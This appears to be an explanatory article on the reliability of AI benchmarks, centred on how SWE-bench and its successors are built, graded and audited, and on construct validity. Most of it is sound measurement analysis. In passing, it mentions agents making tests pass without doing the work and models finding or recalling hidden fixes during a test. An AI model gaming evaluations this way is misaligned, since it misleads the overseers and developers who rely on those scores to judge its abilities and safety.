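# Are AI Benchmarks Reliable, and How Much Should Evaluations Count?

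## How an AI evaluation produces a score

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The best-known kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Each question or task is called an item. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers look at them when choosing a product, and some developers run evaluations to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Most of the systems evaluated are now language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code and produce both.

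Benchmarks began to steer AI research after a funding crisis in the mid-1980s, when American sponsors were pulling out because AI had delivered far less than it had promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, revived support for speech recognition by making researchers submit to regular tests. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, judge that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe the first contest, in 1987, between a Carnegie Mellon University system that followed hand-written rules and a statistical system from the company BBN. The systems were scored on how many words of an unfamiliar recording they transcribed correctly. The statistical system won narrowly that year and clearly the next. Counting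 words was a crude measure, but it settled which approach worked better after debate had failed to. Other branches of AI copied the method. ImageNet, a yearly contest in naming the object in a photograph, began in 2010. The 2012 winner was a large neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Allowed five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label 16.4% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, call that year a turning point. Beating the best existing score has since become the main way to justify a new method, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

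A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their results can't be told apart, and researchers usually respond by building a harder one. ImageNet is a simple example. The winning error rate in its classification contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the contest.

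### One item, from bug report to mark

SWE-bench is one of those harder successors, and its route from a single item to a published score is unusually easy to follow. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test language models on repairs that working programmers had made. They took the repairs from GitHub, a website where programmers keep open-source code and discuss its faults. A user who finds a bug files an "issue". A programmer with a remedy submits a "pull request", a set of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve. Many pull requests also include new tests, short programs that run the code and check the result. A merged pull request with tests therefore supplies nearly everything an item needs: a written description of the problem, the code before the repair, a human-written fix as the reference solution, and a way to check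 other answers.

The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the roughly 11,400 that were merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests on each candidate before and after the human fix, and removed any that would not install or run properly or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 items.

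One of them comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension formatted the "Other Parameters" section of a page wrongly when a certain setting was on. To turn this report into a test, the researchers used a harness, the software that runs a model on test items and collects the scores. The model was SWE-Llama, which the researchers had trained for this kind of repair. It received the text of the issue, some instructions, and the full contents of the files that the human fix had changed, 1,558 lines in all. This made its task easier than a programmer's, since a programmer would have had to find the right files first. The model had to write a patch, a file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add.

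SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The human programmer's version checked the setting first.

No one read the patch to grade it. For each item, the harness restores the project to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The model never sees these tests. The fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, check that the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the human fix, check that the patch has not broken something else. A typical item has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. In the Sphinx case, one test ran the code with the setting off, compared the output with the expected output and failed, so the item scored zero.

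There is no partial credit. A patch that repairs the bug but breaks one existing feature earns the same zero as a patch that does nothing at all. If $r_i$ is 1 when every test for item $i$ passes and 0 otherwise, the score on a benchmark of $N$ items is

$$\text{score} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Pass@1 is the share of items a model resolves when it gets one try at each. In the first round of results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 45 of 2,294 items, or 1.96%.

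SWE-bench grades code with a set of test programs, and its score counts the patches that pass. Other evaluations may use an answer key, a person, or a second language model as the grader. Each kind of grader has weaknesses. Jimenez and colleagues, who created SWE-bench, found that code from models could pass the tests and still be less thorough, less efficient or harder to read than what a human had written.

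Most later systems have attempted the benchmark as agents. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop that let it act over many steps. It can search the code, run it, see what happens and try again, instead of writing one patch from a fixed set of files.

### How SWE-bench Verified came about

By 2024 OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench understated models' abilities, because some items seemed impossible. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting, and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see. In an item from the algebra program SymPy, by contrast, the user reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden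 test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer, so any correct repair would pass.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's original researchers to screen out items with vague problem descriptions or unfair tests. Ninety-three software developers with experience in Python reviewed 1,699 items drawn at random from the benchmark. Three developers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 on how vague the problem description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. The worst of the three ratings counted, and a 2 or 3 on either measure removed the item. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including items with other faults, the review removed 68.3% of the sample. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI chose as many of the time-consuming items as it could, selected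 the rest at random, and published a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

This filter was deliberately strict. One doubtful reviewer in three was enough to remove an item, and OpenAI accepted that it would lose some sound items that way. GPT-4o, with the best scaffold then available, resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the filtered one. Some of the gain may have come from an easier mix, because fewer than a tenth of the 500 remaining items would take a developer more than an hour. But scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had mostly removed impossible items and not merely hard ones.

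SWE-bench Verified scores quickly became standard in announcements of new models. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, after an audit found that some tests were still faulty and that there were signs models had seen the answers.

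### Where error can enter

A benchmark can have problems before any model runs. SWE-bench items are repairs and small additions to 12 Python projects, which are only part of an engineer's work, yet people read the score as a measure of skill in software engineering. A particular item may also be faulty, like the one about the deprecation warning, and the grader then marks a right answer wrong, which is called a false fail. When the tests are too weak to catch a mistake, the grader can mark a wrong answer right, which is a false pass. Because GitHub is public, a model may also have read the human fix during training, a problem that researchers call contamination.

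Other errors arise while the test is running. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a 300-item version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold around the model. A model may also, by chance, solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent with enough freedom may find a way to make the tests pass without doing the work. Competition can distort scores further, because developers who want to rank high have reasons to tune their models to the test and to choose which results to publish. Finally, a high score may not reflect performance on the job, since a maintainer might refuse to merge a patch that passes every test.

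Psychologists have long used two terms to describe faults of this kind, reliability and construct validity, and Church and Hestness would like AI researchers to take both more seriously. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test under like conditions gives the same result. If a person steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it reads 70, 74 and 67 kilograms, the scale is unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. If the scale read 70 every time but was sold as a device for measuring fitness, it would be reliable but lack construct validity, and repeated weighings would not reveal the fault.

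Running SWE-bench ten times would show how much the score varies by chance, but it wouldn't expose a faulty hidden test that rejected the same correct patch every time. Repetition is easy to understand and report, yet Church and Hestness observed that leaderboards, the public rankings of systems by score, rarely include error bars.

### Kinds of evaluation

SWE-bench is a public benchmark, which means anyone can download the items, the tests and the reference solutions. Outsiders can rerun a developer's test and look for mistakes in it, as OpenAI did. The drawback is that model developers can see the test questions too. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt says that statisticians would have locked the test questions in a vault, while machine-learning researchers put them on the internet.

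A private benchmark withholds some or all of its material. ImageNet's organisers released the test photographs but, after the first year, withheld the correct labels, so teams had to submit their answers for marking. OpenAI now favours tests whose items have never been public, and cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. Keeping material private makes contamination less likely, but it costs more, and the more an owner withholds, the more everyone else has to trust the owner.

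A product eval has a narrower purpose. A team builds it from its own data and past failures to test its own application. An insurer that uses an assistant to sort incoming letters might collect a few hundred old ones, including those the assistant recently sent to the wrong department, and rerun the set after every software change. The score would mean little outside the company, but it would help the insurer decide whether to release the next version.

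Safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour, and may use the same items as an ordinary benchmark. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench as one of several tests under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking catastrophic risks, because a model that can do software engineering unaided might also be able to act on its own in ways that are hard to control. A score that is too low makes a model look bad in an advertisement, but in a safety evaluation it could lead a developer to release a system that is more capable than the developer believes. This is why OpenAI removed impossible items from a test on which its models were scoring badly.

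Whether a score can be trusted is a separate question from how much developers, buyers and governments should let it decide. A sound score may be of little use to a buyer whose work looks nothing like the test. But even a rough score may be worth having if the alternative is to go by the opinion of the highest-paid person in the room, as Church and Hestness remember people doing before evaluation.

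## Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity became a technical term because psychologists often had nothing to check their tests against. They can check a test for choosing pilots against records of who later passes flight training. Anxiety is harder to test for, since nobody can observe it directly and experts disagree about what it includes. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a hidden quality a construct and proposed checking a test of it against the theory about it. If the theory of anxiety is right, for instance, scores should be higher on the morning of an operation than a month later, and they shouldn't depend on a person's vocabulary. Psychologists gain confidence in both the test and the theory when such predictions come true, but a failed prediction means that at least one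 of the two is wrong.

Psychologists now look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it claims to, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies them to AI agents. Content validity is how well a test covers the ability it names. An arithmetic test with only addition problems leaves out most of arithmetic, and a "tool use" benchmark may include only tools whose results a program can easily check. Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that they do not simply follow tests of something else. Criterion validity means that scores agree with an outcome outside the test, such as how well an agent later does its job.

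SWE-bench has weak content validity as a measure of software engineering in general, but much stronger content validity as a measure of repairing popular Python projects. So validity depends on the claim someone draws from the score as well as on the test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to grand claims about general reasoning that rest on graduate-level exam questions. Their brief for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), uses the example of GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but people often cite it as proof of a much broader ability to reason. The brief recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

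When a language model takes an exam designed for people, its score is easy to misinterpret. A person who can solve a hard physics problem can almost certainly solve an easy one and follow a simple instruction, so examiners don't need to test everything. Nobody has established that abilities go together this way in language models. A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* thinks very different traits probably explain the behaviour of models and people, even where models mimic people.

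### What 445 benchmark papers reported

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how often benchmark creators supply evidence that their benchmarks are valid. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out papers that did not present a suitable test, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded.

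Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were testing, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as often happens with terms like "harmlessness". So about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Many also relied on convenience samples, meaning data chosen because it was easy to get. These supplied all the items in 12.3% of cases and some of them in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not show how well it handles large numbers.

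Other kinds of evidence were scarcer. About 35% of papers compared their benchmark with others that test something similar, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty were used to compare models in 16.0% of papers, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

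These figures describe what the papers report, and a benchmark with a poor write-up may still be a good test. The review also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight. The coding took a lot of judgement, and on 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The shares are therefore rough, but a gap as large as the one in statistical testing would remain even with a fair amount of miscoding.

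Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the thing to be measured, including what the definition leaves out, and test its components separately.
2. Measure only that thing. If answers must follow a strict format, check separately whether the model can produce the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, for instance by random sampling.
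4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare scores on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

Most of this is ordinary practice in psychological testing. The second item is the hardest to carry out, because a benchmark's creators may not know what else their questions measure.

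### A bias test that rewards careful reading

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, uses multiple-choice questions that deliberately leave out information. For example, a model might be told that a man and a woman both sat a maths exam, then asked which of them failed. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is "don't know", and a model that picks the woman appears to be relying on a stereotype.

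Stanford researchers including Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong say that some bias tests come closer to measuring reading comprehension than bias, according to the Taiwanese news article *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026). A biased model that is good at spotting trick questions will answer "don't know" and look fair, while an unbiased model that misses the trick will choose one of the two people in the question and look biased.

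The strength of the second complaint depends on the scoring. If the score is the share of questions answered "don't know", an unbiased model that guesses will do badly. If the score measures how far the wrong answers lean towards the stereotype, random guesses will roughly cancel out and the model will be rated as fair. Neither method detects a biased model that always notices when information is missing. This matters more as models become more capable, since a model that reads better could improve its score on these questions without becoming less prejudiced. Discriminant evidence would help. If BBQ scores correlate more closely with scores on reading tests than with scores on other tests of bias, the name is misleading. Koyejo also says that benchmarks designed for the same purpose often contradict each other, which is a failure of convergent validity.

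### Chest X-rays without the X-rays

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model to take ReXVQA, a test of reading X-rays with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. They used 100,000 of the public practice questions, with the images removed. On questions held back for testing, the model beat every leading image-reading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions earlier. The trained model had learned to exploit patterns in the wording and answer options, and the fact that some findings are more common than others.

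The same group also tested four leading models on six image and video benchmarks with the visuals removed, without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Some of that is luck. One of the six, a radiology test, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that normally scores 70% could keep most of its accuracy by guessing. But luck doesn't explain all of it. MicroVQA's microscopy questions have five options each, so random guessing should score 20%, yet GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 61.5% with them.

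Test builders commonly look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. On most kinds of question, GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than when the image was removed without telling it, so the usual check may miss part of the problem. A simpler flaw appears in one block of questions used in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), where every correct answer is "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

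Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three of the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions, and on what remained of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The filter is too harsh for that number to mean much. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions, since $1-0.8^3 \approx 0.49$, and those questions would be deleted. GPT-5.1's score is also below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the wording of the surviving questions points to a wrong answer. The researchers recommend the filtered tests only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Their evidence supports the conclusion that a high score on these benchmarks does not show how much a model relied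 on the images, but they do not claim that models never use them.

### Two replication tests that seem to disagree

Critics also point to two benchmarks meant to test whether AI agents can reproduce published research. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, write that agents succeed on CORE-Bench Hard but do poorly on ReplicationBench, although the task is the same. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, say the two use similar methods and conclude that at least one must fail to measure the ability it is meant to.

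The tasks are quite different. In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives a paper's code and data and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. In *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan et al., 2025), the agent receives an astrophysics paper with the key results blanked out, plus the data, and has to write the analysis itself. In an easy item, it counts the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, which would take an expert a few minutes. In one of the hardest, it builds a program that calculates gravitational forces among particles, which could take weeks. An agent that can run existing code may not be able to write the analysis from a paper's description, so a high score on one benchmark and a low score on the other would not contradict each other.

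The scores differed less at first than the argument suggests. GPT-5 scored 18% on ReplicationBench, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists it at 26.7% on CORE-Bench Hard. The wide gap appeared later, when *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected faulty tasks and ran GPT-5 in a different scaffold, where it scored 84.6%. The scaffold alone can change a score greatly. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in one scaffold and 94.9% in another. The subject matter probably explains little of the gap, since GPT-5 also scored 89.5% on 19 CORE-Bench-style tasks that Nadgir and colleagues assembled, mostly from engineering and physics.

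A fair comparison would use the same agent, scaffold and papers, and supply the authors' code in only half of the runs. Until someone does that, the two results are compatible. The confusion comes from using "replication" for both rerunning someone's code and rebuilding their work from a description, and a precise definition would prevent it.

### Looking for hidden abilities in the scores

Another way to find out what tests measure is to compare their results across many models. Psychologists have long done this with latent-factor models, which explain a large number of scores by a few abilities that nobody observes directly. The basic equation is

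$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_{j1}\theta_{i1} + \cdots + \lambda_{jK}\theta_{iK} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $\mu_j$ is the average score on that benchmark. $\theta_{ik}$ is model $i$'s level of hidden ability $k$, and the loading $\lambda_{jk}$ is how strongly benchmark $j$ depends on that ability. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is measurement error, which includes luck and anything peculiar to that test.

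Researchers see only the scores, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations between benchmarks. In the simplest case, with one ability, standardized scores and unrelated errors, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, imply a correlation of 0.72. Researchers choose the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. If several mathematics tests load on one factor and several reading tests on another, the result is both convergent and discriminant evidence. If BBQ, a bias test, loaded mainly on the reading factor, that would confirm the suspicion about it.

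A related approach estimates the chance that a model of a given ability will answer each individual question correctly. The Stanford researchers used a measurement model to separate how safely a language model behaves in any language from how difficult a particular prompt is. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method for auditing benchmarks question by question to see which abilities they draw on.

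Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, hopes that such methods can extract useful information from flawed benchmarks. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, and many imperfect mathematics tests together may measure this better than any single one. This works if the tests have different flaws that average out, but if the same tricks raise scores on all of them, adding more tests will only make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

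Large language models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything, so a factor analysis that ignores size will find a dominant "ability" that mostly reflects how many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) a model has. Similarly, a factor analysis of schoolchildren aged 5 to 15 would link shoe size to vocabulary, but the link would reflect age rather than a shared talent.

Computer scientists had started instead with scaling laws, equations that predict a model's performance from its size. One version condenses existing benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict scores on new tasks. Kearns objects that this version doesn't account for measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the tests used to build it, and its main number again turns out to represent model size.

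Kearns's "structured capabilities" model combines the two approaches. In simplified form, it adds a second equation to the one above:

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_k + \beta_k \log s_i + u_{ik}$$

The size of model $i$ is $s_i$, and $\beta_k$ is how strongly ability $k$ grows with size. The term $u_{ik}$ is the part of the ability that size does not explain, such as the effect of better training data. Size influences abilities, which produce the scores with some error.

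Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, using the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The structured model fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model on measures that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on subtasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law model did. This result is useful, but it only concerns predicting test scores from other test scores, and doesn't show whether the estimated abilities predict performance in real work. The method also requires each language model's size, which the developers of leading commercial models usually keep secret.

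### What a general factor would mean

If a single factor explained most of the differences between models on a wide range of tests, models that do well on one test would tend to do well on the others. One number could then stand in for many and give a fair forecast of results on a test not yet run. But this would not show why the scores move together. The cause might be a general ability to reason, or it might be the amount of computing used in training. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, each tenfold increase in that amount adds about the same gain in estimated ability. The size of the factor also depends on which models are tested. It will look large if they range from tiny to huge, and may shrink if they are similar in size.

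Shared flaws can also create a factor. A model that is good at guessing from the wording would do well on all six of the benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues ran without images. The scores would then correlate, and an analyst might label the factor "visual understanding". To choose a name, the analyst has to go beyond the mathematics and say what the ability is and what else it should predict. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that researchers are still debating what "reasoning" means for an AI system.

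A test can pick out the better system without any theory of what it measures if the test task is also the job the system is meant to do. In the speech-recognition contests of the 1980s, nobody had to define the understanding of speech before counting words, because the systems were meant to transcribe words. When the test is only a stand-in for the job, the ranking can be badly wrong, as it was when a text-only model came first at reading X-rays. Often the error is smaller. When Asadi and colleagues filtered their three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all of them, while the models in second and third place changed on two.

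## Faulty questions and faulty grading

A benchmark can test exactly the right ability and still give a wrong score, because some of its items are faulty or its grader makes mistakes. The size of the error depends on three numbers. Let $a$ be the share of items that a system truly solves. Let $f$ be the false-fail rate, the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and $h$ the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The expected score is then

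$$\text{score} = a(1-f) + (1-a)h$$

If a system solves 80% of the items, and the grader has a false-fail rate of 15% and a false-pass rate of 5%, the score is $0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.69$, which is 11 percentage points below the system's true accuracy. The first term is the share of items with right answers that pass, and the second is the share with wrong answers that pass.

The same grader overstates the score of a weak system. One that solves 5% of the items would score about 9%, and more than half of its marks would be for wrong answers. Grading errors also shrink the differences between systems. The measured score can be rewritten as $h + a(1-f-h)$, so with these error rates a real gap of 10 points appears as 8. As systems improve, more of their answers are right and fewer are wrong, so false fails matter more. The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for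 every system, but they often differ. For example, a model that happens to name its functions as the test's author did will get fewer false fails than an equally good model that doesn't.

### Right answers marked wrong

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 items to be flawed. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix when others would work. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had various other faults.

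An item from pylint, a program that checks Python code, had tests that were too narrow. A user had complained that pylint's diagram-drawing tool ignored type hints, the labels that show what kind of data a function expects. The human fix included a new function called "get_annotation", and the hidden tests load that function by name. If a model fixed the tool but gave its function a different name, the tests would crash before checking the result. In an item from SymPy, the tests were too broad. The original pull request had repaired three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The item's description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often repaired that fault and failed because of the other two.

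OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified items it audited, but it picked those items for their difficulty, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flaws it found cover about 82 of the 500 items, or 16%. A model that solved everything else and never guessed a hidden requirement would therefore score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about three points for legitimate improvement. This ceiling is approximate because a model can pass a flawed item by luck or by recalling the human fix from its training, and OpenAI found that several models could recall the fix for some items. The 362 items outside the audit probably contain few tests that reject correct work, since o3 passed them consistently, but they may well contain tests that are too weak.

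Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched all 500 items for tests that reject correct work. They gave two language models the description and the hidden tests, and asked whether every fix a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. For 117 items, or 23%, both models' answer was no. One of these concerns a date-picking widget in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The widget crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, and the only requirement in the description is that it stop crashing. The test passes only if the widget returns the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the widget already did with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

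A model's opinion of a test is weak evidence by itself, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran the code. They had a model loosen only the suspect requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that the 30 highest-scoring public submissions had produced for these items. All of these patches had originally failed only the tests of the fix itself. With the loosened tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test will let more patches through, so they did the same to 79 items whose tests neither model had objected to, and 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed in this second group came from five items, where the ones they inspected had usually missed part of the problem.

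Counting every rescued patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved items to each of the 30 submissions' totals, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu regard this as an upper limit, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. Still, the distribution of the suspect tests fits OpenAI's findings. The two models flagged 85% of the items that no submission solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of submissions solved. Most of the items left unsolved are faulty once the best systems have solved nearly all the sound ones.

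### Wrong answers marked right

Finding false passes requires checking solutions that passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, did this by making the tests on SWE-bench Verified harder to satisfy. They had a model write tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. The model also wrote deliberately faulty patches that could still pass, then added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 submissions. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

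One of their examples is a Django item about passing a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The original tests use only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches fail the new test, which uses a number as the password.

Whether those 25 passes were false depends on how much a fix should handle beyond the description. A careful programmer would probably include the conversion. But the description doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a critic could call the new test too wide, the fault OpenAI found in the SymPy item. Estimates of the false-pass rate also vary widely with the method. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500 items, whereas an earlier tool, UTBoost, had strengthened them for 10. A patch can also behave differently from the human fix without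 being wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 77 passing patches that behaved differently from the human fix, and attributed 46.8% of the cases to similar but diverging implementations and 27.3% to patches that changed more behaviour than the human fix had.

Stricter tests lowered the leading submissions' scores by an average of 14.6 points, while looser tests raised them by a median of 9. If both corrections were fully justified, the leaders' scores would be only 5 or 6 points too high, but nearly 120 of each submission's 500 marks would be wrong. This estimate is rough, since some of the patches that passed only under the looser tests would fail the stricter ones. Still, it shows why a plausible total is poor evidence that the individual marks are right.

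### An 80% score on a benchmark that was 30% broken

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, had built SWE-Bench Pro from longer tasks and published 731 of them, which come from 11 actively maintained projects. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited them too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

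An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 items as possibly broken. Those items then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 items broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each item and together judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted that the announcement coincided with the release of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

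A score of 80.3% is possible even if 30% of the items were broken, because "broken" includes tests that were too lenient as well as tests that were too strict. Some rejected correct work, while others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass.

A model can score above 70% even when 30% of the items are broken. A score of 80.3% means 587 items passed. The agent-assisted review left 531 sound items, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Weak tests were the main fault in about 30 items according to the agent-assisted review and about 69 according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed some 26 to 36 others whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. It could have done so by guessing the missing detail from the surrounding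 code, remembering the human fix, or finding the fix during the test.

In October 2026, Scale AI researchers, working with the AI company Reflection AI, released a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* how models and 23 software engineers reviewed the 731 items, repairing 391 and discarding 89. The most common fault in the items themselves was a requirement that appeared only in the hidden tests, which affected 141 items. One of these asked for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to use the name of the application's folder if the usual name was unreadable, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No system had solved the item in the original version. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in a comparison solved it. Another item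 had the opposite fault. It asked for a cache, a store of recently used data, but its tests checked only what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

When a hidden test didn't match the instructions, the engineers rewrote the instructions and never changed the test. If the test itself was at fault, they dropped the item. After each rewrite, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix had to solve the item from the new text and pass the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking a reviewer whether the text looks clear.

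Other researchers have screened the same 731 items for their own purposes. For *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write tests, a model scored the quality of the existing ones and 461 items reached the required standard. The counts from the different reviews are not interchangeable:

| Reviewers | What they counted | Items out of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents with a final human decision | Broken items | 200 (27%) |
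| OpenAI, five engineers per item | Broken items | 249 (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two models | Tests that reject some reasonable fixes | 258 (35%) |
| *SWEPatchTest*, a model | Tests below a quality threshold | 270 (37%) |
| Dan and colleagues, models and engineers | Items repaired or discarded | 480 (66%) |

The last figure is the highest partly because it includes minor repairs. In 223 items, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, such as a script that ran all of a project's tests when it needed to run only a few. The other four figures are between 27% and 37% despite different methods, but they may not refer to the same items. Fault rates can also be low. In the screening for *SWEPatchTest*, 110 of the 113 items in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, met the standard.

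Neither OpenAI nor Scale AI was a neutral judge of the benchmark. Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, took a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, when OpenAI was already winding down its work with the startup, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Scale AI had far more reason than OpenAI to protect the benchmark. But Scale AI's own team repaired or removed so many items that the audit is hard to dismiss as commercial rivalry.

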